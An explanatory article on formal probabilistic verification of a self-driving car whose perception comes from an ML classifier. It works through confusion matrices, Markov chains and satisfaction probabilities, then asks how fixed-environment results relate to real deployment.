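# Does verifying an ML-enabled agent against a fixed environment state give guarantees in deployment?

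## The agent, its perception and the probability of meeting a requirement

Formal verification uses mathematical proof and exhaustive calculation to establish whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, but an autonomous agent, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot, is harder to verify. It acts on what it perceives, and its perception usually comes from machine learning (ML), in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules. Such a program makes mistakes. One way to verify the agent anyway is to fix the true facts about its surroundings, treat perception as a source of random errors at known rates, and compute the probability that the agent meets the requirement. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021)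 computes this probability for a car driving towards a stretch of sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing.

### From the sidewalk to the brake

The car moves along a row of road cells in time steps, and the sidewalk lies beside one of the cells. The environment state is the set of true facts about the agent's surroundings that the model records. Here it is what is on the sidewalk, and it takes one of three values, pedestrian, object or empty. A camera takes an image of the scene, and a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, gives the image one of the same three labels. That label is the observed state. The controller, the component that chooses actions, uses the label and the car's position and speed to make the car speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The car moves, the camera takes a new image, and the loop repeats. *Formal Verification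 Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway, and notes that the lane-keeping systems already in ordinary cars are similar.

The controller has no access to the environment state. In the model of Badithela and colleagues, it treats every label as correct. If the label is "pedestrian", it follows a plan for stopping beside the sidewalk. If the label is "object", it slows to the lowest moving speed and keeps going, and if the label is "empty", it accelerates towards its maximum speed.

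The damage from a classification error depends on its type and timing. If the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for an object, the car slows down, which is part of the correct response. If it reports an empty sidewalk instead, the car accelerates. The car can recover from a wrong label fifty cells away if later labels are correct, but it has no time to recover from one at the last moment. The classifier's error rate alone therefore does not determine how often the car fails.

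### Two requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time. Badithela and colleagues use linear temporal logic, in which a formula is true or false of a single run, an infinite sequence of states. Formulas combine simple statements about a moment, such as "the speed is zero", using connectives (and, or, not) and temporal operators. "Always p" is true if p is true at every moment, and "eventually p" is true if p is true at some moment. Other operators include "next", which refers to the following moment, and "until", as in "p until q".

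Call the road cell just before the sidewalk the stopping cell. The two requirements are then easy to state in English: if there is a pedestrian, stop in the stopping cell; if there is no pedestrian, do not stop there. The second one becomes

always ( pedestrian, or not (car in stopping cell and speed zero) ).

The first requirement becomes a statement that at every moment, if there is a pedestrian and the car has reached or passed the stopping cell, then the car is standing still in that cell. Two consequences are easier to see in this form than in the English version. A car that stops for the pedestrian and then drives on while the pedestrian is still there breaks the requirement, because it applies at every moment. A car that stops well short of the stopping cell and never moves again satisfies it, so Badithela and colleagues add a third requirement, that the car must not stop anywhere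 earlier.

Both formulas refer to the environment state, not the observed state. So if a car brakes because its classifier mistook a trash can for a pedestrian, the run violates the requirement even though the controller worked as designed.

### Why error rates stand in for the network

It would be better to prove something about the classifier itself. The classifier is typically a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations with trained parameters, and researchers have programs that prove properties of such networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the main track settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The largest network had 138 million parameters and took 150,528 input values per image.

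These results are strong but narrow. Most of the image problems concern whether the network's answer holds under any small change to a particular picture. One set of problems involves camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another involves object detection, the task closest to the car's, but it replaces the main part of the detector with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. Such a proof covers only images close to the original picture, so it doesn't extend to a pedestrian who was never photographed. Networks for perception can also have billions of parameters, and Mitra and colleagues judge that this puts most realistic, state-of-the-art networks out of reach of verification.

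Faster programs would not solve the deeper problem that nobody can write down exactly what the classifier is supposed to do. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) states a desirable property, that for any image containing pedestrians, whatever the weather or camera angle, the system detects and avoids them all. To check this, a verifier needs a description of the set of images that contain pedestrians. No exact description exists, and a procedure that could identify those images without error would already be the perfect classifier. *CAMUS* therefore proposes including a driving simulator in the proof. The simulator's settings specify where each pedestrian stands, so the property can be expressed, but it then applies only to pedestrians as the simulator draws them.

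In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) propose specifying the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, the requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object" can be stated without defining what an object looks like in pixels. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, takes the same approach. The two sidewalk requirements are also system-level, because they constrain where the car stops.

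The network's mistakes still have to enter the calculation somewhere, and in the sidewalk example they enter through a confusion matrix, a table giving, for each true class, how often the classifier reports each class. To fill it in, one takes a test set of labelled images and computes, for each pair of classes,

C(i, j) = (test images of true class j that the classifier labels i) / (all test images of true class j).

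Badithela and colleagues use this one in their simulations:

| Reported class | True: pedestrian | True: object | True: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Each column adds up to one. According to the first column, the classifier recognises a pedestrian 10 times in 15, calls the pedestrian an object 2 times in 15, and reports an empty sidewalk 3 times in 15. If the test set held equally many images of each class, overall accuracy would be 31/45, or about 69%, but this figure would not distinguish the error that slows the car from the error that speeds it up.

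The matrix records that difference but little else. It doesn't include distance, lighting or what the classifier reported a moment earlier. It also doesn't include how common pedestrians are, because each column is conditional on the true class. Its rates come from one set of images, and Mitra and colleagues stress that these images must accurately reflect the conditions in which the system operates.

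### A Markov chain small enough to solve by hand

A Markov chain is a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. A list of states, an initial state and the probability of each transition define the chain. The probabilities of the transitions out of each state must add up to one. Labels record which simple statements are true in each state, so that temporal logic formulas can refer to those statements. The probability of a finite path is the product of the transition probabilities along it. The satisfaction probability of a requirement is the total probability of the runs that meet it.

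Suppose a pedestrian is on the sidewalk and the car has a simplified controller. The car rolls forward at constant speed until the classifier first reports a pedestrian, then brakes immediately and stays stopped. We can model this with two states, rolling and stopped. From rolling, the car moves to stopped with probability 10/15 = 2/3 and keeps rolling with probability 1/3.

Suppose the car has three time steps before it reaches the sidewalk. It stops at the first step with probability 2/3, at the second with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and at the third with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. The total probability that it stops is 26/27, or about 0.963. The remaining 1/27 is the probability that the classifier misses the pedestrian at all three steps.

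Without the deadline, let p be the probability that a rolling car eventually stops. At each step, the car either stops, with probability 2/3, or keeps rolling, with probability 1/3, in which case its chance of eventually stopping is still p. So p = 2/3 + (1/3)p, which gives p = 1. This does not guarantee that the car will stop in time for a pedestrian three steps away.

If the sidewalk is empty, the requirement becomes "do not stop". The chance of a false report of a pedestrian is 3/15 = 1/5 per step, so the car passes without stopping with probability (4/5)³ = 0.512. If an object is there, that probability is (13/15)³, about 0.651. The same car and classifier therefore have three different satisfaction probabilities, one for each environment state. Taking more looks at the sidewalk helps only when a pedestrian is there. With ten steps instead of three, the chance of missing the pedestrian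 every time falls to 1 in 59,049, but the chance of passing an empty sidewalk without stopping also falls, to about 11%.

Probabilistic model checking uses algorithms to compute the probability that a model satisfies a requirement. For a complicated formula, the software first builds a small automaton that tracks how much of the requirement a run has met or broken so far. It then attaches the automaton to the chain and solves one equation per state, like the one for p. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the technique to work in the 1980s on algorithms that make random choices. Engineers have since applied it to airbag systems, pacemakers and wireless protocols, and an analysis of Bluetooth involved models of more than ten billion states. Mature tools include PRISM and Storm. Badithela and colleagues gave an algorithm that builds the full chain, with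 positions and speeds, from a confusion matrix and a controller, and then used Storm to check it.

Computing the number is therefore seldom the doubtful part. If the chain is right, 26/27 is right.

### Claims about a model and claims about a car

A theorem about a model holds for everything that fits the model's definitions. For example, Badithela and colleagues used software to derive the car's plan for pedestrians from the requirements, so the car provably meets them as long as every label is correct. They also prove that the probability computed on their chain equals the satisfaction probability they define from the confusion matrix. That theorem guarantees the calculation is correct, but not that the matrix is accurate for any actual road.

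The figure 26/27 is a probability within a model, a chain with particular transition probabilities, and it would be correct even if no such car existed. A prediction about a deployed system is a different kind of claim, for example that the car will stop in time on about 963 of the next thousand occasions when it approaches an occupied sidewalk. Algebra cannot establish that prediction, and observations can count against it.

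Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the connection into a formula. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model together with the data used to build it. An operational guarantee is a falsifiable statement about a real system in its real surroundings. Between them stand the assumptions:

(abstract guarantee holds) and (assumptions hold) ⇒ (operational guarantee holds).

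Model checking supplies the first item on the left, and the second has to come from evidence about the world. When the requirement is probabilistic, the operational guarantee must also be about frequencies, for instance that the car stops on at least 96% of approaches, so one bad approach cannot refute it. The assumptions would be easier to check if people wrote them down, but in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, Li and colleagues found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified and that those about neural networks were rarely explicit.

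Verification has long included assumptions about the environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in environment E. The guarantee depends on how much E contains. In the classic successes, Seshia and colleagues explain, engineers let the environment do anything within broad constraints, typically more than a real one could do. A successful verification then also holds in the real environment. For city traffic, an equally permissive model produces so many spurious failures that the result is useless.

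Fixed-state analysis goes to the opposite extreme by assuming that one environment state is true and unchanged for the whole run. E shrinks to a single fact, such as "there is a pedestrian, and there always will be". The answer becomes precise and takes little computation, but the real environment may now do things that the model leaves out. This practice is common, and the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) warns that the assumption of a static, known environment can often remain implicit and may limit the usefulness of such models. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* that any mismatch between model and system might weaken or even invalidate the guarantees in deployment.

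Proof cannot close this gap in an open and changing setting. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) concerns software written by AI agents, but its reasoning also applies to cars. Certifying that a model includes every condition that matters requires a specification of those conditions, which is itself another model. We therefore cannot be certain that a model includes them all, but some models still have far better support than others.

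A satisfaction probability computed for one unchanging environment state supports a prediction about a car on an actual street only if at least four conditions hold. Someone must know what is on the sidewalk, or how likely each possibility is. A pedestrian on the sidewalk must stay there. The classifier's error rates must be accurate for the light and distances the car encounters. Finally, missing a pedestrian once must not make the classifier more likely to miss the same pedestrian again.

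## Computing the probability for one known, unchanging environment

If all four conditions hold, the method of Badithela and colleagues gives the satisfaction probability. It takes five inputs:

- a confusion matrix C
- a controller K, which maps the agent's present state and a label to the agent's next state
- a requirement φ in linear temporal logic
- the agent's initial state, which for the car is a position and a speed
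- the true environment state, written x_e

The result applies only to this x_e. If a trash can replaces the pedestrian, the calculation has to start again from a different column of the matrix.

### From labels to transitions

Once the classifier has produced a label, nothing random remains, because the controller and the car's dynamics fix the next state. The probability of moving from state s₁ to state s₂ is therefore the probability of getting a label that leads there:

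Pr(s₁, s₂) = sum of C(y_e, x_e) over all labels y_e for which K takes the agent from s₁ to s₂.

The rule needs a sum because different labels can have the same effect. For example, when a car with a maximum speed of 1 is one cell short of the stopping cell, the labels "object" and "empty" both keep it moving at speed 1, because its lowest moving speed is also its maximum. If the sidewalk holds an object, the car keeps moving with probability 11/15 + 2/15 = 13/15. The label "pedestrian" makes it stop, with probability 2/15. Every label leads to some next state, so the probabilities out of each state add up to one.

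In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) still use this sum, with a separate matrix for each environment condition because one pooled matrix can be too coarse.

### From transitions to a satisfaction probability

As before, the probability of a finite path is the product of its transition probabilities. Temporal logic formulas describe infinite runs, though, and a single infinite run usually has probability zero. The standard solution is to assign the product to the path's cylinder set, which is the set of all infinite runs that begin with that path. These values determine a unique probability for every set of runs definable by a temporal logic formula. They therefore determine the satisfaction probability P(s₀ ⊨ φ), which is the probability that a run starting in state s₀ satisfies the formula φ.

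Badithela and colleagues define this probability a little more loosely, as a sum of the probabilities of finite paths. Taken literally, that sum would count some runs twice, once for a path and again for its continuation. This does not affect the method, because model checkers compute the standard quantity. The later journal version, *Task-Relevant Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, specifies that it deals with "regular safety" requirements, for which every violation shows up after finitely many steps and a finite automaton can detect it. The car's requirements are of this kind, since each states that something must always hold.

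### Building the chain

The algorithm fills in a table with one row and one column for every state of the system:

1. Set every entry to zero.
2. Pick a state s and a label y.
3. Compute the next state, s′ = K(s, y).
4. Look up C(y, x_e), the probability of that label given the true environment state.
5. Add this probability to the entry in row s and column s′.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every combination of state and label.

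The finished table, together with the initial state, is the Markov chain. In the car example, 65 positions and 11 speeds (0 to 10) give 715 states, and three labels per state require 2,145 additions. The work grows linearly with the number of classes. If the controller makes random choices, step 5 also multiplies by the probability of each choice.

Proposition 1 of the paper, the theorem already mentioned, is that this chain gives the same P(s₀ ⊨ φ) as the definition. Classification errors are the only source of randomness, so the chain has the same transition probabilities as the definition, and therefore the same paths and path probabilities. The proof matters because a mistake in the construction would make every later number wrong.

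But if a real classifier tends to miss the same pedestrian in thirty consecutive images, the definition and the chain give the same wrong probability for the car, and Proposition 1 is still true.

### A car with no room to spare

For the experiment, Badithela and colleagues put the sidewalk beside cell 57 of a 65-cell road, so the stopping cell is cell 56. At each step, the car moves forward a number of cells equal to its current speed and can change its speed by at most 1. The classifier's error rates come from the matrix above, which they call CM 1. They don't name a trained network or image set behind CM 1, so the results are for a hypothetical classifier.

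One case is simple enough to work by hand. A pedestrian is on the sidewalk, and the car starts in cell 1 at speed 10, which is also its maximum. If it brakes as hard as it can from the first step, it covers

10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55 cells

and comes to rest in cell 56. There is no slack, so the car has to brake at every one of ten decisions.

At the first nine, the labels "pedestrian" and "object" both slow the car, and one of them appears with probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15. At the tenth decision the car is in cell 55 at speed 1. Here "object" no longer helps, because the controller for objects never goes below speed 1, so the label has to be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping is

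(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895.

In other words, the car fails to stop for the pedestrian about 91% of the time. (An earlier preprint of the paper prints this result as 0.895, which is a misprint.)

The value 0.0895 is the probability that the car stops in the right cell, as the paper's captions describe it. The formal requirement is stricter because the car must also stay there for as long as the pedestrian does. If the controller kept responding to new labels after the stop, a false "empty" would eventually set the car moving again, so the probability of never leaving would be zero over an infinite run. The value therefore makes sense only if the run effectively ends when the car stops.

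The same path gives the probabilities for the other two environment states. The car stops needlessly for an object with probability (13/15)⁹ × 2/15 ≈ 0.037, and for an empty sidewalk with probability (5/15)⁹ × 3/15, or about 1 in 98,000. By comparison, a car that starts at speed 1 and can't go any faster can stop within one step, so only the label it gets in cell 55 matters.

| Initial and maximum speed | Pedestrian: stops | Object: does not stop | Empty: does not stop |
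|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.0895 | 0.963 | 0.99999 |

The fast car's results in the last two columns are near-perfect because it rarely manages to stop at all, and so rarely stops needlessly. Its perception is no better, since the classifier is the same.

The probability of stopping, shown in the first column, also has an upper limit of 10/15 for any choice of speeds, because the car can come to rest in cell 56 only by arriving from cell 55 at speed 1 with the label "pedestrian". The simplified car in the previous section had the same classifier but stopped in time with probability 26/27, because it needed only one correct report out of three.

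### How the result changes with speed

For the other speeds, the car can reach the stopping cell in many ways, so Badithela and colleagues used Storm to compute the probability that it stops there. With a pedestrian on the sidewalk, this probability falls as the maximum speed rises. It also falls as the initial speed rises, because a faster car covers more ground per step and has fewer chances to correct a wrong label.

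The one exception is that, with a maximum speed of 10, a car that starts at 10 does slightly better than one that starts at 9. The authors attribute this to the exact fit between the braking distance and the road. At an initial speed of 10, the right action is always to brake, so mistaking the pedestrian for an object does no harm until the last step. This would no longer hold if the sidewalk were a few cells further away. They describe the choice of cell 57 as arbitrary, apart from leaving the car enough room to stop, so this small difference is weak evidence about fast cars in general.

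For a car that starts at speed 1, any maximum speed from 3 upwards gives practically the same result, because the car would go much faster only after several false reports of an empty sidewalk in quick succession. The probability of three in a row is only (3/15)³ = 0.008.

With no pedestrian present, the trends reverse, and the probability of correctly driving on rises with the maximum speed. Badithela and colleagues also find that the car is more likely to meet this requirement when the sidewalk is empty than when it holds an object, even though CM 1 has more false reports of pedestrians for an empty sidewalk (3/15) than for an object (2/15). This is because the controller keeps the car fast, and therefore hard to stop, after correct "empty" labels, but slows it after correct "object" labels to a speed at which one false "pedestrian" label is enough to stop it. When the maximum speed is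 1, the labels can't have this effect, and the car does better with an object (0.867) than with an empty sidewalk (0.800), consistent with the error rates.

### Precision and recall

Engineers often summarise a classifier by its precision and recall for one class. For pedestrians, recall is the share of actual pedestrians that the classifier labels as pedestrians, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Most classifiers can trade precision for recall by accepting weaker evidence, so that they miss fewer pedestrians but raise more false alarms. Developers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall.

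To study the trade-off, Badithela and colleagues build a matrix from a precision p and a recall r:

- If there is a pedestrian, the classifier reports one with probability r. It divides the remaining 1 − r equally between "object" and "empty".
- If there is an object or an empty sidewalk, it falsely reports a pedestrian with probability FP/2, where FP = r(1/p − 1).
- It divides the remaining probability in these two cases four to one between the correct label and the wrong one.

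As the paper notes, this matrix is one of many with the same p and r. The formula for FP also assumes that the test set has the same number of images of each class. On a road where pedestrians are rare, the same error rates would give a lower precision, because false alarms would make up a larger share of the pedestrian reports.

As expected, they find that with a maximum speed of 5, high recall with low precision makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian and less likely to drive past an object or an empty sidewalk. Low recall with high precision does the reverse. They conclude that maximising either measure cannot satisfy all the requirements.

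How much each side of the trade-off costs depends on the speed, as the two hand-solvable cars show. The values below come from putting two pairs of p and r into the construction:

| Speed | Environment state and requirement | p = 0.9, r = 0.6 | p = 0.6, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian: stops | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| 1 | Object: does not stop | 0.967 | 0.700 |
| 10 | Pedestrian: stops | 0.081 | 0.567 |
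| 10 | Object: does not stop | 0.995 | 0.923 |

For the slow car, switching to the high-recall classifier raises one probability by 0.30 and lowers the other by about 0.27. For the fast car, the gain is 0.49 and the loss is 0.07. A developer who looked only at precision and recall would see the same trade-off for both cars.

The paper's remark that favouring recall is "not always the best strategy" follows from counting a needless stop as a violation, just like a missed pedestrian. The method doesn't weight the two by severity. Someone who considers a missed pedestrian a thousand times worse would still be right to choose high recall, and could use the method to work out how many needless stops to expect as a result.

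### What the method is good for

The method is best for comparisons, because these can hold even if the matrix is somewhat inaccurate. For example, it can show which errors matter. CM 1 has a recall of 10/15 for pedestrians. If the other 5/15 were all misclassified as "object", the car starting at speed 10 would stop with probability 10/15, or 0.667. If they were all misclassified as "empty", the probability would be (10/15)¹⁰, or about 0.017. The car is almost forty times as likely to stop in the first case, although recall is the same in both. Training the classifier to stop labeling pedestrians "empty" would therefore make this car much more likely to stop, even if the classifier still mistook them for trash cans.

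Another use is to compare controllers. The slow car decides from a single label, which seems wasteful given that it has seen the sidewalk more than fifty times. Suppose it instead stops if at least two of its last three labels are "pedestrian". With a pedestrian there, the probability of stopping rises from 0.667 to 20/27, or 0.741. The probability of passing an object rises from 0.867 to 0.951, and that of passing an empty sidewalk from 0.800 to 0.896. The new controller is better in every environment state, with no change to the classifier. Representing it requires adding the last two labels to the chain's states, which makes the chain up to nine times as large but still tiny. The improvement depends on errors being independent from one step to the next, because using three labels doesn't help if the classifier makes the same mistake on all three.

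*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of construction to TaxiNet, a real network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle from each camera image. The researchers sorted positions into five classes and headings into three. They measured the confusion matrices on 11,108 images and used the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

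They also compared the system with a guarded version. The guard checks the network's internal values for patterns that tend to accompany large errors, and when it finds one, the system discards the image and takes another. About 82% of the images passed. Accuracy on these was 76% for heading, up from 70%, and 66% for position, up from 62%. In the model of the whole system, these modest gains lowered the probabilities of both failures.

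The matrices also revealed weaknesses in the network. It recognised a left-pointing heading in 96% of cases but a right-pointing one in only 52%, which the researchers suspect is due to the camera's position. It never made a large error that put the aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line, but it often classified an aircraft as on the line when it was off it. Developers can use these findings even if they don't trust the final probability to three decimal places.

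The calculation can also be reversed to find the error rates that would achieve a desired satisfaction probability. Badithela's Caltech thesis does this in the chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*. There, the car must meet its requirement for pedestrians with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10 units. The chapter samples many confusion matrices, computes the satisfaction probability for each, and fits a straight line below the results. The line gives a minimum recall of 1.02 − 0.063d, and never less than 0.6. The classifier would need a recall of about 0.96 at a distance of 1, and about 0.71 at a distance of 5. A perception team can test its classifier against such a figure without knowing about the controller. The line is an estimate rather than a proven bound because it is fitted to sampled matrices.

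Certification is much harder. The thesis describes its satisfaction probabilities for an actual object detector as low compared with the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ often expected in such applications. According to the thesis, better detectors, additional sensors and tracking objects between images should help.

All these uses also need a requirement that captures what the engineer wants, and small changes in a formula can matter. In the 2021 paper, the formula for pedestrians covers every cell from the stopping cell to the end of the road, so a car in cell 57 violates it. The thesis and *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) use a shorter formula, which requires the car to be standing still if there is a pedestrian and the car is in the stopping cell, cell 56. But at speed 3 the car moves from cell 54 to cell 57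 in one step and is never in cell 56. Taken literally, the shorter formula therefore counts driving past the pedestrian as a success, and a model checker would include such runs in the satisfaction probability without warning.

### What the formula leaves out

Most of the method's assumptions are visible in the term C(y_e, x_e), which depends only on the label and the true environment state.

- **Position.** The classifier is as accurate from cell 1 as from cell 55, and the car can see the sidewalk from everywhere on the road. The authors' later confusion matrices do vary with distance.
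- **Earlier labels.** Because these have no effect on the term, the calculation can use the factor 12/15 nine times over, and the figure of 0.0895 depends on this entirely.
- **Sampling error.** The method treats the entries of C as exact, although a finite test set only yields estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues address this for TaxiNet by computing confidence intervals, but their software could not handle runs of more than four steps within two hours. The plain calculation took less than a tenth of a second for thirty.
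- **Location.** The classifier can be wrong about what is on the sidewalk but not about where it is. The 2023 paper states this openly as an assumption of perfect localisation.
- **The car itself.** The brakes always work, and the car always moves exactly as many cells as its speed. With real brakes, the speed-10 car would sometimes miss the stopping cell even if every label were right.
- **Time.** The symbol x_e has no time index, so whatever is on the sidewalk at the start stays there to the end. Badithela and colleagues say that they "leave dynamic environments for future work", and they name environments that react to the agent as a further open problem.

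Păsăreanu and colleagues also state that their analysis assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test images are drawn independently from it. They call relaxing these assumptions challenging but important.

The last assumption is that x_e is available as an input. An engineer doing the analysis can set it to "pedestrian", but the car has to rely on its camera to detect what is on the sidewalk. Badithela and colleagues address this in one sentence, remarking that if the probability distribution over true environment states is known, one can compute the probability that the system as a whole meets its requirement.

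## When the true environment state is unknown

A fixed-state result is a conditional probability. Badithela and colleagues define the satisfaction probability "given the true state of the environment", which in the usual notation is P(φ | x_e). The slow car's 0.667 is the value when x_e is "pedestrian". If nobody knows what is on the sidewalk, an engineer has to combine the values for all the environment states.

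### The average and the minimum

One way to combine them is to take the average. This requires a prior, a probability distribution over environment states held before any observation in the run. If b(x_e) is the prior probability of x_e, then

P(φ) = sum of b(x_e) × P(φ | x_e) over all environment states x_e.

The other way is to take the lowest of the conditional values, which requires no prior. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) compares the two ways for a general class of models in which the agent stays in one of several environments for the whole run but doesn't know which. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced these models to design a single controller with guaranteed performance in every environment.

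Take a hypothetical car that should stop if there is a pedestrian and drive on otherwise. Suppose its satisfaction probability is 0.60 with a pedestrian, 0.95 with an object and 0.99 with an empty sidewalk. The car drives on a quiet street and a busy one:

| | Satisfaction probability | Prior, quiet street | Prior, busy street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Object | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
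| Empty | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | | 0.9825 | 0.865 |
| **Minimum** | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For the quiet street, the average is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.9825. The car, the classifier and the controller are the same on both streets, so the averages differ only because of what is on the sidewalks.

The mix of failures also differs. In 10,000 approaches on the quiet street, we should expect 175 failures: 135 needless stops and 40 failures to stop for a pedestrian. On the busy street, we should expect 1,350 failures, of which 1,200 involve a pedestrian.

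### Which number belongs in a safety claim

The average is useful because it predicts how often these cars will fail. An insurer or a city that wants to know this has to account for how often the cars meet pedestrians, which the minimum doesn't include. On the quiet street, the minimum would suggest a failure rate of 40%, when the actual rate is under 2%.

But a good average can hide terrible performance in a rare state. A car that has no camera and never stops always fails when there is a pedestrian and always succeeds otherwise, so its average success rate on the quiet street is 0.99. The car that tries to stop averages 0.9825, so a safety claim based only on this average would favour the car that never stops.

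An average supports a claim about every state only if it is extremely high. Bordais and Raskin show that if the rarest environment has prior probability d and the average is at least 1 − dε, then the satisfaction probability is at least 1 − ε in every environment. On the quiet street, d is 0.01, so we would need an average of at least 0.9999 to conclude from the average alone that the car stops for at least 99% of pedestrians. The average could be 0.9825 even if the car never stopped for a pedestrian.

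The case for the minimum is that it holds for any prior. If the three conditional values are right, no change in the number of pedestrians can bring the average below 0.60. The minimum also reflects the risk to a person on the sidewalk, who faces a 40% chance that the car fails to stop, however many sidewalks elsewhere are empty.

The minimum depends on which states the engineer lists, and adding a state can lower it but never raise it. If the list includes "pedestrian completely hidden behind a van", the minimum may drop to nearly zero, so a developer can get a higher minimum by listing fewer states. The minimum also gives a needless stop the same weight as a missed pedestrian. If a new classifier had values of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.65, the minimum would rise from 0.60 to 0.65, and the main drawback would be many more needless stops. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), which extends the worst-case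 approach to agents with imperfect observations, warns of a similar problem with rewards. If one expert describes an environment using larger rewards than the others do, the resulting plan may be biased towards that environment.

Designing a controller for the worst case can also produce odd behaviour. Suppose the car without a camera knows only that the sidewalk is either occupied or empty. Always stopping succeeds with probability 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and never stopping reverses these probabilities. The car can achieve a minimum of 0.5 by tossing a coin, and no policy has a higher minimum. If the designer knows the prior probability p of a pedestrian, the best policy is to bet on the likelier state, which succeeds with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This probability is lowest, at 0.5, when p is 0.5. Bordais and Raskin prove that the best minimum a controller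 can guarantee, or at least approach, always equals the best average under the least favourable prior. In this example, designing for the worst case therefore amounts to assuming that half of all sidewalks are occupied.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) mentions one compromise between the two, conditional value-at-risk, which averages over only the worst share of cases. For the worst 5% of approaches, it would be 0.88 on the quiet street, because that 5% consists of all the approaches with pedestrians and some with objects. On the busy street it would be 0.60.

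Aviation regulators have faced a similar choice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large airliners in the United States, and its guidance document *AC 25.1309-1B* measures risk as an average probability per flight hour. Some failures are latent, meaning nobody detects them when they occur, and an airplane can fly with one until a second failure causes an accident. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) states that the earlier regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying designs that permit this. The new rule keeps the limits on average risk and adds "specific risk" criteria for latent failures. For example, applicants must limit the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. One new provision doesn't apply if the system meets a conditional requirement, which is to stay within the average-risk limits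 even assuming that the latent failure has already happened.

The FAA's use of both kinds of number seems right for the car too, although the parallel is imperfect because a latent failure is a fault in the airplane and a pedestrian is a normal part of a street. A claim that the car is safe for pedestrians should use the conditional value for pedestrians, here 0.60, while a forecast of how often the car will fail should use the average for the streets in question. If a developer publishes all the conditional values, other people can calculate the average for their own streets.

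### Requirements that hold trivially

The choice of environment state also determines which requirement the analysis tests. If there is a pedestrian for the whole run, the requirement not to stop without one is true whatever the car does. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The requirement to stop for pedestrians is vacuous in the other two states, because it only applies if there is a pedestrian. For the car that starts at speed 1 and can't go faster, the classifier from the previous section gives these values:

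| Environment state | Stop for a pedestrian | Don't stop without one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.667 | 1 (trivially) | 0.667 |
| Object | 1 (trivially) | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Empty | 1 (trivially) | 0.800 | 0.800 |

An engineer who checks the pedestrian requirement with x_e set to "empty" will get a probability of exactly 1. This result is correct but provides no information about the car, because a car with no brakes would get the same result. With an imperfect classifier, a probability of exactly 1 is a good reason to check whether the requirement ever applied.

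Badithela and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only the requirement that applies in each state. Taking the minimum across their three sets of results therefore means comparing missed pedestrians with needless stops.

Averaging can bring the problem back in a less noticeable form. On the quiet street, the slow car's average for the pedestrian requirement alone is 0.01 × 0.667 + 0.99 × 1, or about 0.997. Nearly all of that comes from approaches with no pedestrian, where the requirement doesn't apply, and even the car with no brakes would score 0.99. This is easy to fix, either by averaging the combined requirement in the last column, so that every state tests something, or by reporting the probability of stopping given that there is a pedestrian, which is 0.667.

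### Why the car's own report cannot settle the matter

The car cannot choose the right conditional value just by relying on its classifier's report, for example by using the value for pedestrians whenever the classifier reports a pedestrian. The confusion matrix gives the probability of a report given the true state, but the car needs the probability of the state given the report, which also depends on how common each state is.

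Consider 15,000 approaches on the quiet street, with one image from each and the error rates of CM 1:

| True state | Approaches | Share reported as "pedestrian" | Reports of "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 150 | 10/15 | 100 |
| Object | 1,350 | 2/15 | 180 |
| Empty | 13,500 | 3/15 | 2,700 |

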